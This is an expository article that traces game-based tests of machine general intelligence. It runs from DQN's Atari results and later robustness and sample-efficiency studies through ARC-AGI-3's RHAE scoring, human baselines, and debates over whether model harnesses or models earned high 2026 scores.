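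DQN received the score as a number, which Adams and colleagues allowed. DeepMind also limited each reward to between −1 and 1 so that the same settings would suit games with very different scoring. As a result, gains of 10 and 100 points gave DQN the same reward, which is a handicap in games where some targets are worth far more than others.

People also had to prepare each game before DQN could learn to play it. According to *A Comparison of learning algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2014), someone had to find where a game kept its score in the console's memory and identify what ended the game. The platform supported 61 games at the time.

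**Breadth.** The games included boxing, car racing and shooting, which are very different activities to a person, but they all ran on a console with a joystick, one button and cartridges of about four kilobytes. Parr notes that the graphics were too crude to pose a difficult object-recognition problem. DQN's input was also limited to four images covering less than a third of a second, so it could not take into account anything earlier that had left no trace on the screen. *Half-Life*, where a player has to remember the way through a building, would have been a very different challenge.

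DeepMind reported how long DQN trained but didn't include it in the score. The program had about 460 times as much practice as the tester, and in *Frostbite* it still reached only 6% of the tester's level. One defence is that the tester already had relevant knowledge. Kumaran and Hassabis observe that a person who tries *Breakout* already knows how to bounce a ball off a wall. That explains much of the gap, but a generally intelligent machine should also be able to apply what it knows to a new game, and DQN had no prior knowledge to apply.

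### One general method and 49 narrow players

"DQN" can refer to the learning method or to a network trained by that method. Much of the disagreement about the 2015 result comes from confusing the two.

The method was fairly general. With the same code and settings, it produced a good player for more than half of the games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, says this made its success more convincing than success on one hand-designed task. The method also did well on one of the roadmap's main requirements, that new tasks shouldn't need reprogramming. Adding a fiftieth game would have taken some preparation and 38 days of play, but no new learning algorithm.

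Each trained network could play only one game. Josiah Hanna, who teaches reinforcement learning at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, tells his students that the network trained on *Breakout* can't play *Pong*. Both games involve hitting a ball with a paddle, and a child who had learned one would understand the other almost immediately. DQN had to train a separate network for the second game, which took another 38 days of game experience.

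Suppose someone had put all 49 networks into one machine, with a small program to recognise the game and choose the right network. The machine would be a big switch statement, though it would look much like a single player with 49 skills. It would be better than the kind Adams and colleagues feared in one important respect, because a learning method, rather than programmers, would have produced its routines. But it still couldn't use anything it had learned about one game to play another. Testers could expose this by giving it a new game and only two hours to practise.

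### Two readings of the result

DeepMind presented DQN as a step towards general intelligence. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the company, and Kumaran called it the "first demonstration of a general purpose learning agent" that could go directly from raw pixels to actions on a wide variety of tasks. Hassabis told Choi, in *Google AI Learns Classic Arcade Games From Scratch*, that nobody had previously built "a single general-learning system" that could master such a range of tasks from experience.

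These claims are reasonable if "agent" and "system" mean the learning method, but wrong if the words mean one trained player, as a newspaper reader could easily have assumed. Hassabis was more cautious about what the program understood. SiliconANGLE (2015) quotes him saying it wasn't yet building "conceptual knowledge or abstract knowledge", and reports his view that general-purpose AI was "many decades off".

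Goertzel replied the same week in *Google DeepMind's new Video Game AI*. He admired the work and called it solid progress, but didn't think it was a breakthrough. He argued that simple video games are so constrained that a program can handle them while ignoring much of what matters in the real world, and that people can tune a program heavily for "games of this type" without tuning it for any particular game. To impress him, DeepMind's system would have to learn new domains, not just new games in a domain people had already configured it for.

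Goertzel had a rival AGI design, but the details of DQN support his point about tuning. Combining pairs of frames compensates for flickering objects in Atari games. Four small grey images are enough for games in which nearly everything important is visible and moving. Limiting rewards to between −1 and 1 suits games that award points frequently. None of these choices is specific to *Breakout*, but together they suit the Atari console very well.

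DeepMind's best answer is that earlier programs needed far more help, because their designers had to decide which features of the screen mattered, while DQN found useful features itself. The general approach has also spread beyond Atari. Parr notes that people have since applied reinforcement learning to problems including harder games, power management in data centres and robot control. These applications are good evidence for combining reinforcement learning with deep networks, but weaker evidence for DQN itself, because people usually have to choose new inputs, actions and rewards for each domain.

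The two sides also count domains differently. Boxing and driving have little in common for a person, but in both games DQN works with stacks of small grey images, a short list of actions and a stream of rewards. Counting 49 games as 49 domains therefore exaggerates DQN's range, although counting them as one task ignores how different the successful strategies are.

Goertzel's demand for new domains is fair, even though the video-game scenario in the roadmap he helped to write required only new games. That scenario was meant to be a complete test only if its tasks covered all fourteen areas of competence. On a generous count, DQN covers four: perception, attention, actuation and learning. By the roadmap's standard, that would be interesting progress only if the system had done equally well in several scenarios, and DQN was tested in only one.

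## What later Atari experiments showed

We can't determine from DQN's scores what its networks learned. A network that wins at *Pong* may have learned to follow the ball or picked up some other pattern that usually goes with winning. One way to find out is to change the game slightly after training and see whether the network still plays well.

### Changing the game after training

In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) did this with *Breakout*. They trained A3C, a deep-learning method that Mnih and others introduced after DQN, on the ordinary game, then tested it on altered versions without further training. They compared it with their own system, the Schema Network, which learns rules of cause and effect, such as what happens when the ball hits a brick, and plans backwards from a reward. The table shows average scores.

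| Change to *Breakout* | A3C | A3C with extra information about objects | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paddle sits a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| A wall stands in the middle of the screen | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| The bricks reappear somewhere else after each hit | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| There are three balls to juggle and no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

The Schema Network averaged 36.3 on the ordinary game, so moving the paddle did not lower its score, but A3C scored almost nothing with the paddle moved. Kansky and colleagues assumed that people would cope easily with these changes, but they didn't test any people.

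The comparison has other weaknesses. The Schema Network received a list of objects instead of a picture. A3C had only 200,000 frames of practice, a thousandth of what DQN had, and without its score on the ordinary game we can't tell how far its performance fell. A further experiment is more convincing because both systems trained until they stopped improving. The player lost a point for hitting bricks of two colours and gained one for hitting any others. The colours appeared in random places during training, but in the test all the bricks that lost points were on one side. The Schema Network aimed for the other side and averaged 5.8 points. A3C favoured neither side and averaged −3.8, or 1.6 with the extra information.

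In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested people as well. Their HackAtari collection has more than 224 variations of 33 Atari games. They couldn't edit the games' code, which is proprietary, so they overwrote values in the console's memory during play. Most of the changes make a game easier or leave it about as hard, so that a lower score can't be explained by added difficulty. In *Freeway*, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped the cars. In *Space Invaders*, they moved the player's shields sideways by as little as one pixel.

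In their *Pong* example, the computer-controlled opponent moves up and down to follow the ball, so its position is a good guide to the ball's height. Earlier research had found that networks use this guide, and that their scores drop when the opponent disappears or behaves differently. Diagrams of which parts of the screen influenced one network had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so the network seemed to be following the ball. In the HackAtari version, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the player, which removes the guide without making the game harder for someone watching the ball.

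In the human study, about 130 people recruited online each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes. They then played the ordinary version and an altered version for 15 minutes each. Average scores were higher on the altered version in 13 games, slightly lower in *Bank Heist* and noticeably lower in *Ms. Pac-Man*, where the altered version had a new maze. The researchers suggest that players were tired or had learned a safe route through the old maze. The second explanation would mean that people can also overlearn a particular screen.

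The deep-learning programs did much worse. The most robust, IMPALA, lost over half its score in 10 of the 15 games, and the others, including DQN, lost more. All had trained with sticky actions, so they were responding to the screen rather than relying on memorised moves, but they often responded to the wrong things on it.

The study probably exaggerates the contrast between people and networks, though. Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 games partly because most of the programs did badly on the altered versions. People always played the altered version last and could keep learning, while the networks no longer could, so some of the human improvement may be due to practice. Across a broader set of about 30 variations, IMPALA's average stayed above the level of a human expert. But none of this explains why a network would do worse at an easier game.

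People can also change their goal in a game. In *Frostbite*, a player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* lists other goals that someone who knows the game could adopt immediately, such as touching every floe exactly once, dying as quickly as possible, or beating a friend narrowly enough to avoid embarrassing them. DQN would need retraining for each goal, because its network estimates only future points.

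### Learning in two hours

*Frostbite*, where DQN reached only 6% of the tester's level, also became the standard example of slow learning. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* reports that an improved version of DQN was below 3.5% after two hours, compared with about 1.5% for random play. The improved version reached 19% after 116 hours, 46% after 231, and eventually 83%.

Two of the paper's authors tried the game themselves after watching two minutes of expert play on YouTube. One scored 7,810 after about 15 minutes of practice, and the other scored 6,710 after no more than 20. The tester had averaged 4,335. The trial was informal, it compared single games with an average of 30 games, and the players had a theory to defend. Even so, the difference between 20 minutes and several hundred hours is too large for these flaws to explain.

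Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, made the comparison properly, with 300 people and 90 simple games in the style of the General Video Game AI competition. They measured learning efficiency as:

Efficiency = (levels completed ÷ levels in the game) × (levels completed ÷ steps taken)

In *Bait*, the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key. Someone who completes all five levels in 1,000 steps has an efficiency of 1 × 5/1,000, or 0.005. Double DQN, the corrected version of DQN, needed 250,000 steps for two levels and never completed a third. Its efficiency was 0.4 × 2/250,000, or 0.0000032, about 1,600 times lower. Across the 90 games, Double DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 and more than 10,000 times less efficient in 22.

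The researchers' own program, EMPA, was within a factor of ten of human efficiency in 79 games, and often did better than people. It tries to work out a game's rules by calculating how well each possible set predicts what has happened so far. It then uses the most probable set to simulate the results of its actions. To learn more, it makes objects touch that it has never seen touch. When the researchers replaced this strategy with random exploration, EMPA failed badly in many games.

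EMPA had a lot of help. It received the objects and their positions instead of a picture, and it searched for rules in the same language that people had used to write the games. It still had plenty to learn, because that language allows more than 10^37 different games with just ten types of object. But it began with the ideas of objects, collisions, goals and ways to win or lose, which DQN's networks lacked.

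Other researchers kept the screen as input and tried to make programs learn more from each hour of play. Their usual test, Atari 100k, allows a program 100,000 actions in each of 26 games, or about an hour and 51 minutes of game time per game. This is close to the two hours of practice the tester had. EfficientZero, the program in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), learns to predict the results of its actions and then searches through those predictions, so in effect it builds its own simulator. It was the first program to beat the tester on both the mean and the median, with 190% and 116%, and it beat the tester in 14 of the 26 games.

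*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) introduced BBF, which is more closely related to DQN. BBF has a much larger network and updates it eight times per step, while DQN makes one update every four steps. Such frequent updates can make a network fit its early experience too closely, so BBF scrambles part of what it has learned at regular intervals. With sticky actions, it roughly matched DQN using one five-hundredth as much play. This was true across the 26 benchmark games and across 29 others, which is good evidence that its design wasn't specific to the benchmark.

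The newest version is in Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox's *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026). In November they reported that averaging the estimates of five BBF networks raised the score from 0.84 to 0.96, where 1 is the human level, but took about eight times as much computing. The score isn't a record, because BBF exceeds 1 with eight updates per step, and they used two to save money and time. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) ranks a successor of EfficientZero first.

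Both BBF figures are interquartile means, which average only the middle half of the results. This stops a few huge scores from dominating, but it also excludes the worst failures, which matter most for judging generality. The table shows how unevenly two recent programs performed after two hours. The scores come from *NASDAQ* (2026), a paper named after its program, and the percentages are human-normalised scores calculated from the reference values in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026).

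| Game | Human tester | DreamerV3 | NASDAQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Boxing* | 12.1 | 82 (683%) | 75 (624%) |
| *Breakout* | 30.5 | 10 (29%) | 17 (53%) |
| *Alien* | 7,128 | 1,118 (13%) | 1,183 (14%) |
| *Amidar* | 1,720 | 97 (5%) | 158 (9%) |
| *Freeway* | 29.6 | 0 (0%) | 13 (44%) |

### Beating the tester in every game

Programs with unlimited practice had a milder version of the same problem. By 2020 the standard set had grown to 57 games, and the best programs beat the tester in 51 or 52 of them. DeepMind's MuZero scored 27,469% in *Beam Rider* but did no better than random play in *Venture*. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) described the program of the same name, which was the first to beat the tester in all 57.

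The last few games were difficult for two main reasons. In some, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player may need hundreds of actions to earn the first point. In *Skiing*, the player gets no reward until the end of the run, when the game adds five seconds for every missed gate, so it is hard to tell which early mistakes mattered.

Agent57 builds on an earlier DeepMind program, Never Give Up, which gives itself a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations:

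Total reward = game reward + β × novelty bonus

A high β makes Agent57 explore, and a β of zero makes it play only for points. Agent57 also varies the discount factor for delayed rewards. DQN used a factor of 0.99, which makes a point 1,000 steps away worth about 0.00004 of a point now. Agent57 can raise the factor to 0.9999, which makes the same delayed point worth about 0.90.

No single setting suits every game. A discount of 0.9999 let an older program beat the tester at *Skiing* but made it unstable across the full set of games. Never Give Up therefore trained with many combinations of β and discount, for the same amount of time each. Agent57 has 32 combinations and a controller that tracks which have recently scored best and uses those more. DeepMind also gave it separate networks for game points and novelty bonuses, and doubled the length of the sequences it learns from.

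Agent57 needed up to 5 billion frames per game, or about 2.6 years of game time, to beat the tester in 51 games. It needed 78 billion frames, or 41 years, to do so in *Skiing*. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes a successor, MEME, that learns much faster. MEME scored 41,049 in *Alien* after 200 million frames, the number DQN trained on, while Agent57 scored only 3,094 after a billion.

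Agent57 made progress towards a general learning method, because its controller did tuning that researchers would otherwise have had to do for each game. But it learned every game separately, and beating the tester at 57 games doesn't show that it could learn a 58th in an afternoon. The games were also public. DeepMind designed Agent57 to overcome earlier programs' failures on them, and it kept no games back for a final test.

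### Disputes over the human baseline

Agent57's perfect record also depends on the human scores used for comparison. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* compared the tester's scores with world records for 58 games. On a scale where the tester scores 100%, the median world record is about 4,400%. Rainbow, which combines six improvements to DQN, had a median of about 200% on that scale, but 4.2% on a scale where the world record is 100%. Later programs have closed much of the gap, and the best medians in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) are about 51% on the world-record scale.

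World records are the right comparison for claims that a program is superhuman, but they are a poor pass mark for general intelligence because almost nobody could match them in one game, let alone 58. An ordinary player with limited practice is a better choice, but one tester isn't enough. In *Skiing*, the tester was so good that a perfect run would score only 108%. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, DeepMind's 2015 follow-up to DQN gives the tester 15,693 points, while *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* gives 6,952. DQN's score is 13% with the first figure and 30% with the second.

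The rules of play can matter as much as the choice of human player. In an easy game such as *Atlantis*, where a good program never dies, a 30-minute limit allows six times as many points as a 5-minute one. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* retested Rainbow with sticky actions, all 18 joystick actions and no information about lost lives. Rainbow's median score fell from 4.2% to 2.6% of the world record. That drop is nearly as large as the difference between DQN and Rainbow when both follow the same rules.

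Sticky actions and random starting positions are meant to expose programs like the Brute, which replays memorised moves. According to Machado and colleagues, the Brute once beat the best learning method in 45 of 55 games. Researchers still disagree about whether the randomness should apply during training as well as testing. The creators of the program Go-Explore switched it off in training and got record results in *Montezuma's Revenge*. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* argues for the same conditions in training and testing, as in most real tasks. The issue hardly matters for BBF, because sticky actions didn't significantly lower its scores.

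### The head start people have

The best defence of DQN is that people don't start from nothing. A reviewer of *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* objected that DQN and a human player are doing different tasks, because the human has spent years solving related problems. A 30-year-old has been awake for roughly 175,000 hours, about 190 times as long as DQN practised each game. The paper accepted the point but argued that it supported its case, since a machine meant to learn like a person should also start with prior knowledge.

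EMPA's results suggest that the reviewer was largely right about why DQN learned slowly, since a program with suitable knowledge built in learned about as fast as people. Lack of prior knowledge is a weaker defence for Agent57, which needed 41 years of *Skiing*, or about 361,000 hours, twice the waking life of that 30-year-old. The defence is weaker still for the altered games. Prior knowledge helps people see what matters in *Pong*, but a network that depends on its opponent's paddle hasn't learned to follow the ball.

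Today's general-purpose models already know a great deal before they play. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) gave several of them the rules of 20 Atari games and paused the action while they chose their moves. Programs trained for a single game still came first in 14 of the 16 games where a comparison was possible. The general-purpose models often misjudged which way things were moving, or got stuck repeating old sequences of actions. The models tested, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are no longer the newest, and each run lasted only 30 seconds, so the results are weak evidence of how well a current model would play after two hours of practice.

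The altered games are strong evidence against any claim that DQN's trained networks from 2015 were general. The networks were specialised, often to one exact version of one game. The case for the learning method is much stronger, because later methods based on it needed far less practice and eventually mastered the whole set of games. These experiments don't settle whether a single agent could use what it learned in one game to learn the next with less practice.

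## Scoring how quickly a machine learns a new game

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, scores a machine by how many actions it needs to work out an unfamiliar game and finish it, so practice lowers the score. Most of its games are secret. Earlier tests used Atari games that had been public for decades, and even the programs that learned quickly practised each one for about two hours. Like Chollet's earlier grid puzzles, ARC-AGI-3 treats intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. However, the player has to act to find anything out, whereas the puzzles showed the solver everything at once.

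### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games. Each appears as a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, a player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. A language model learns from its prompt that it is playing a game and should win, and how to reply. The model then has to explore, work out how the game behaves, decide what probably counts as winning, and plan how to achieve it.

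As with the grid puzzles, the designers tried to rely only on ideas from early childhood. For the games, these include gravity and the idea that some things act on purpose. The games contain no letters or numbers, and no conventions such as green meaning "go". Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far.

Several of the design rules target the shortcuts that narrow systems use. The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. For example, if the separate solutions had 200 lines each, a joint program of 200 lines would fail the games. To rule out luck, the designers ran a million random actions and required that they beat no level after the first. A random player can sometimes beat a first level, which happens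 once in 355 attempts in the game ls20.

The most important defence is keeping most of the games secret. Only 25 are public. ARC Prize uses another 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models over the internet, accepting a small risk of leaks. The last 55 are fully private and reserved for a competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently, so preparing on the public games should help less than it did with the grid puzzles.

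A trial contest in summer 2025 showed why the number of actions matters. The winner, StochasticGoose, used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the screen. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, this program and the runner-up tried as many actions as they could to find a winning combination by chance.

### From actions to a score

ARC Prize calls its score Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE (pronounced "Ray"). For each level that the machine finishes, the basic formula is:

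Level score = (h ÷ a)²

Here h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the machine took. Suppose the baseline is 10 actions. A machine that takes 20 actions scores (10/20)², or 25%, and one that takes 100 actions scores (10/100)², or 1%. A machine that never finishes the level scores zero. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking and running other software don't affect the score.

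Without the squaring, those two machines would score 50% and 10%, which the foundation thought gave too much credit for slow solutions. The forum commenter momom2 objects that the squaring has no good justification and makes the score informative mainly near human level. The second objection is fair, because a machine that cuts its actions from 100 to 50 rises from 1% to 4%, while one that cuts them from 20 to 10 rises from 25% to 100%. Steady improvement can therefore look like years of very low scores followed by a sudden jump.

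Later levels count for more. The first has a weight of 1, the second 2, and so on. The game's score is the weighted average of its level scores. The invented example below has six levels, so the weights add up to 21.

| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | Machine's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 25% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 0.75 |
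| 4 | 40 | 50 | 64% | 2.56 |
| 5 | 25 | 25 | 100% | 5.00 |
| 6 | 50 | Not finished | 0% | 0.00 |

The machine scores 10.56 ÷ 21, or about 50%. Its overall score is the unweighted average of its scores on all the games.

Two caps limit these scores. The first credits a machine with at most 1.15 times the baseline's efficiency on any level. Without it, a trick for finishing a 20-action level in two would outweigh the rest of the machine's results. The paper's text gives a maximum level score of 115%, but its formula squares the 1.15, which gives 132%. The second cap limits a game's score to the weighted share of levels completed, so a machine that finishes five of six levels can't score more than 15/21, or 71%.

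Because a machine can score more than 100% on a level, it can make up for a poor score on another. If it scores 115% on each of the first five levels and 60% on the sixth, it gets 99.3% for the game. Under these rules, a machine could fall slightly short of the baseline on a few levels and still reach a total of 100%, although ARC Prize has said that a total of 100% means matching or beating the baseline on every level.

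Testing is expensive, so ARC Prize also stops a model when it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. The foundation considers the effect on scores negligible, since a level finished that slowly would earn at most 4%. But stopping prevents the model from reaching later levels, which count more toward the score and which it might have played well.

### The people behind the baseline

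ARC Prize (2026) said in its launch announcement that humans score 100%. This means that people can solve every game, although few individuals could solve them all, so it is not the average person's score. The foundation paid members of the public to try the games at a test centre in San Francisco, with about ten people per game and one attempt each. It kept a game only if at least two of them finished it.

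ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten people who tried the public game r11l finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. Across the 25 public games, which are easier than the hidden ones, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded.

The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it, leaving out anyone who got stuck. If the number of finishers is even, ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle counts. Only two out of 14 people finished the last level of bp35, so the "median human" for that level is the one who took more actions.

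This makes the standard stricter than it sounds. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published play records that the average tester would score 48%. OpenAI had an interest in showing that the test is hard for people too, but the 42% success rate makes the estimate plausible.

At launch, the baseline was even stricter. It was the second-best player on each level, and no level could earn more than 100%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) dates the change to 14 April. The old baseline rewarded luck, because in at least one level an early choice made without enough information could make the best result impossible. The old cap also meant that a player who comfortably beat the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100% overall. According to ARC Prize, the two changes together raised scores by only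 about half a percentage point, so they account for almost none of the later rise.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

The launch announcement reported a score of 0.26% for frontier AI. In the April paper, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.5%. The next models did little better, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes two ways they failed. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory. In one game it concluded that it was watching some kind of timer and spent the opening clicking on that assumption. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced more hypotheses, including correct ones, but didn't commit to them. In a game about reflections it identified the mirror effect, then kept considering whether the game was *Tetris*, *Frogger* or *Pong*.

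The table shows how quickly the official scores rose. ARC Prize bases these scores on the semi-private games, not the public ones. The last column shows scores from tests with a "Provider Adapter", which improves the model's memory.

| Model | Date of result (2026) | ARC Prize's own harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Launch | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
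| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November–December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |

On 24 July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) called that model's result a new high score, but GPT-6 Astra beat it less than six weeks later. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September, reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track what was happening. EMPA did something similar in the earlier experiments with simple games, but its creators had given it a language for writing the rules.

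A newer version had reached 100% by 18 November, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) ("GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but users point out flaws"). ARC Prize announced its results for the year on 4 December. The scores in the last two rows of the table and the 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra are from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

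Quite different performances can produce the same score. Astra could have scored 62.7% by learning every game a little slowly and finishing each level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, since (1/1.26)² is about 0.63. It could also have matched the baseline on the levels it finished but failed the last levels of many games, which would mean it had not learned some of them.

RHAE also does not measure the cost of thinking. Astra's best run cost about $18,800, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $130 a session, plus $5 for each game they solved. They got through an average of nine games a session, so people cost less than $20 a game. The median human attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. Astra learns these games in fewer actions than people do, but costs about 20 times as much per game.

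The competition entries had to be much cheaper because they run on limited hardware without internet access. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56% and that the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which scored 75.56 on the contest's public leaderboard with an open model on a single graphics processor in nine hours. This entry tries a few actions at a time and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts.

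Leaks are much less likely to have affected these results than Astra's, because the fully private games never pass through a company's servers. But the entrants built their systems for this contest, while Astra is a general product. A strong result from a general model on the fully private games would combine both advantages.

### What two memory settings changed

Any test of a language model needs a harness, the software that shows it the game, keeps its notes and carries out its moves. In April, the foundation said that its official leaderboard would use the same very plain harness for every model, which it described as using no harness. It feared that people would build their own understanding of the games into the software, so the score would measure "the amount of human intelligence" behind the harness. The IQ-test program and the chatbot persona had raised the same problem.

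OpenAI thought the plain harness caused a different problem. Its models reason privately before they act, and the harness deleted that reasoning after every move. On the next move, GPT-5.6 Sol could see its earlier moves and the brief notes in its replies, but not the plans and insights behind them.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record could hold only about 42 screens, while an efficient player may need a few hundred actions to finish a game. By the last level, which counts most, the record no longer showed how the model had learned the basic rules.

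OpenAI changed two settings. One kept Sol's private reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. Neither setting gives the model any information about the games, and OpenAI uses both in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming agent.

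Sol's 38.3% isn't comparable with Claude Opus 5's official score of 30.2%, which came from the harder semi-private games. The Decoder made this comparison when it reported that Sol had overtaken Opus 5. With the plain harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

Chollet replied to OpenAI that he had no objection to general settings that were open to every customer and not developed for this test. He accepted that comparisons are less equal when companies use different settings, but thought this was tolerable if they reported the settings and the cost. The official *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now has two categories. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations.

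### Did the harness or the model earn the 99.9%?

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the higher figure in its summary. Constantin (2026) took the opposite view of the same result in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*.

There is a reasonable case for preferring the lower score. Models using the plain harness were warned from the start that their whole reply would carry over to the next turn. A generally intelligent player who knows that only written notes will carry over should learn to write good ones. Using the same harness for every model also makes it easier to attribute a difference in scores to the models themselves. And because a provider's stored reasoning is opaque, outsiders can't check exactly what passes from one move to the next.

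Constantin's title overstates the harness's contribution. Sol had essentially the same two aids and scored 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra scored 99.9% on harder ones, so most of the difference must come from the model. The memory settings let Astra use an ability it already had, but they can't have supplied the rules of games that OpenAI's engineers weren't supposed to have seen.

Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort also suggest that poor memory limited its score, and that extra thinking partly made up for this by reconstructing what the model had forgotten. With the Standard harness, raising the effort from medium to maximum lifted the score from 38.6% to 62.7%. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every setting in that range.

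People keep their thoughts between moves, so the Provider Adapter is the fairer comparison with the human testers. The Standard harness is still useful for comparing models, but it partly tests note-taking. Claude Fable 5.2 scores well above GPT-6.2 Astra on it, although Astra has a perfect score when it can keep its reasoning.

A more serious doubt about the 99.9% is that RHAE doesn't measure training. A company could generate thousands of games in the same style and train a model on them. The foundation calls this domain-specific overfitting and tries to discount it, but it can't inspect a company's training data. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this with Astra, but if it did, the low number of actions would partly reflect earlier practice.

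### Harnesses built by other groups

Before the launch, a team at Duke University went further than keeping a model's reasoning. It built a harness that stores everything the model has seen and done and lets the model search that history by writing Python code. The team worked with three public games, and the foundation then tried the harness with Claude Opus 4.6 on the rest of the public set. With the harness, the score rose from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of the game tr87 but stayed at 0% in bp35.

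The foundation took this as clear evidence that harnesses built around particular games don't carry over to new ones, but its own example is less clear. Neither tr87 nor bp35 was among the three games the team had worked with, and the harness carried over to tr87. It failed on bp35, which only 2 of 14 people could finish, compared with 6 of 12 for tr87. Opus 4.6 may have been too weak for bp35 even with a good memory. Alexis Fox, who led the paper on the Duke harness, later won first place with co-authors in ARC Prize's 2026 paper competition for the same basic idea of a complete, searchable history.

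In August, NVIDIA (2026) reported a perfect score for AVO, a programming agent, using Claude Opus 5. NVIDIA first built AVO to speed up code for graphics processors, and it once ran continuously for seven days on that task. AVO keeps a lasting memory of what the agent has tried, and a supervisor steps in when the agent repeats itself without making progress. For the games, NVIDIA kept this agent and built a new interface that gives the model each screen as text.

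AVO finished all 183 levels of the public games in 6,624 actions. NVIDIA contrasts AVO's 100% with Opus 5's official score of about 30%, but warns that the gap doesn't measure AVO's contribution, because the test conditions differed. One difference is that AVO played the public games. A perfect score on those games means little by itself, since the foundation has released a program that gets 100% by replaying human moves.

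AVO's memory and supervisor look like general aids, because NVIDIA developed them for very different work. The interface is harder to judge, because NVIDIA based parts of it on VISTA, another system for playing these games. VISTA had also finished all 183 levels with Opus 5, but needed about 14% more actions. Some of what people had learned about the public games may have influenced the interface's design, even if nobody wrote down a rule. A run on the semi-private games would show how much this matters.

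The Schema harness seems to lie nearer the specialised end. Strands Agents, which makes a toolkit for building AI agents, classes Schema and a similar system, WorldModeler, as specialised harnesses. Its own harness keeps a log outside the model and retrieves only the relevant parts. In the research behind that design, it achieved similar scores on ARC-AGI-3 with a sixth to a quarter as much paid text. Strands Agents is a competitor, so its label for Schema deserves some caution. But if a general log does about as well, a high score doesn't require whatever special help Schema provides.

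Strands Agents reports 99.95% with Opus 5, presumably on the public games, since outsiders can't run the others. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a system that goes further by having the model improve its own harness. As it plays, the model stores memories, writes reusable skills and revises its instructions. In earlier trials, the system started *Pokémon Red* and *Pokémon Emerald* with no tools made for those games and got through the early and some of the middle stages. If a machine builds its own aids while it learns, people haven't done that part of the work for it.

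### Games made for people

ARC-AGI-3's games leave out much of what makes ordinary video games hard. A player can think for an hour before each move, never has to read a story or follow a sound, and usually finishes within minutes. A machine that masters these games may still struggle with commercial ones.

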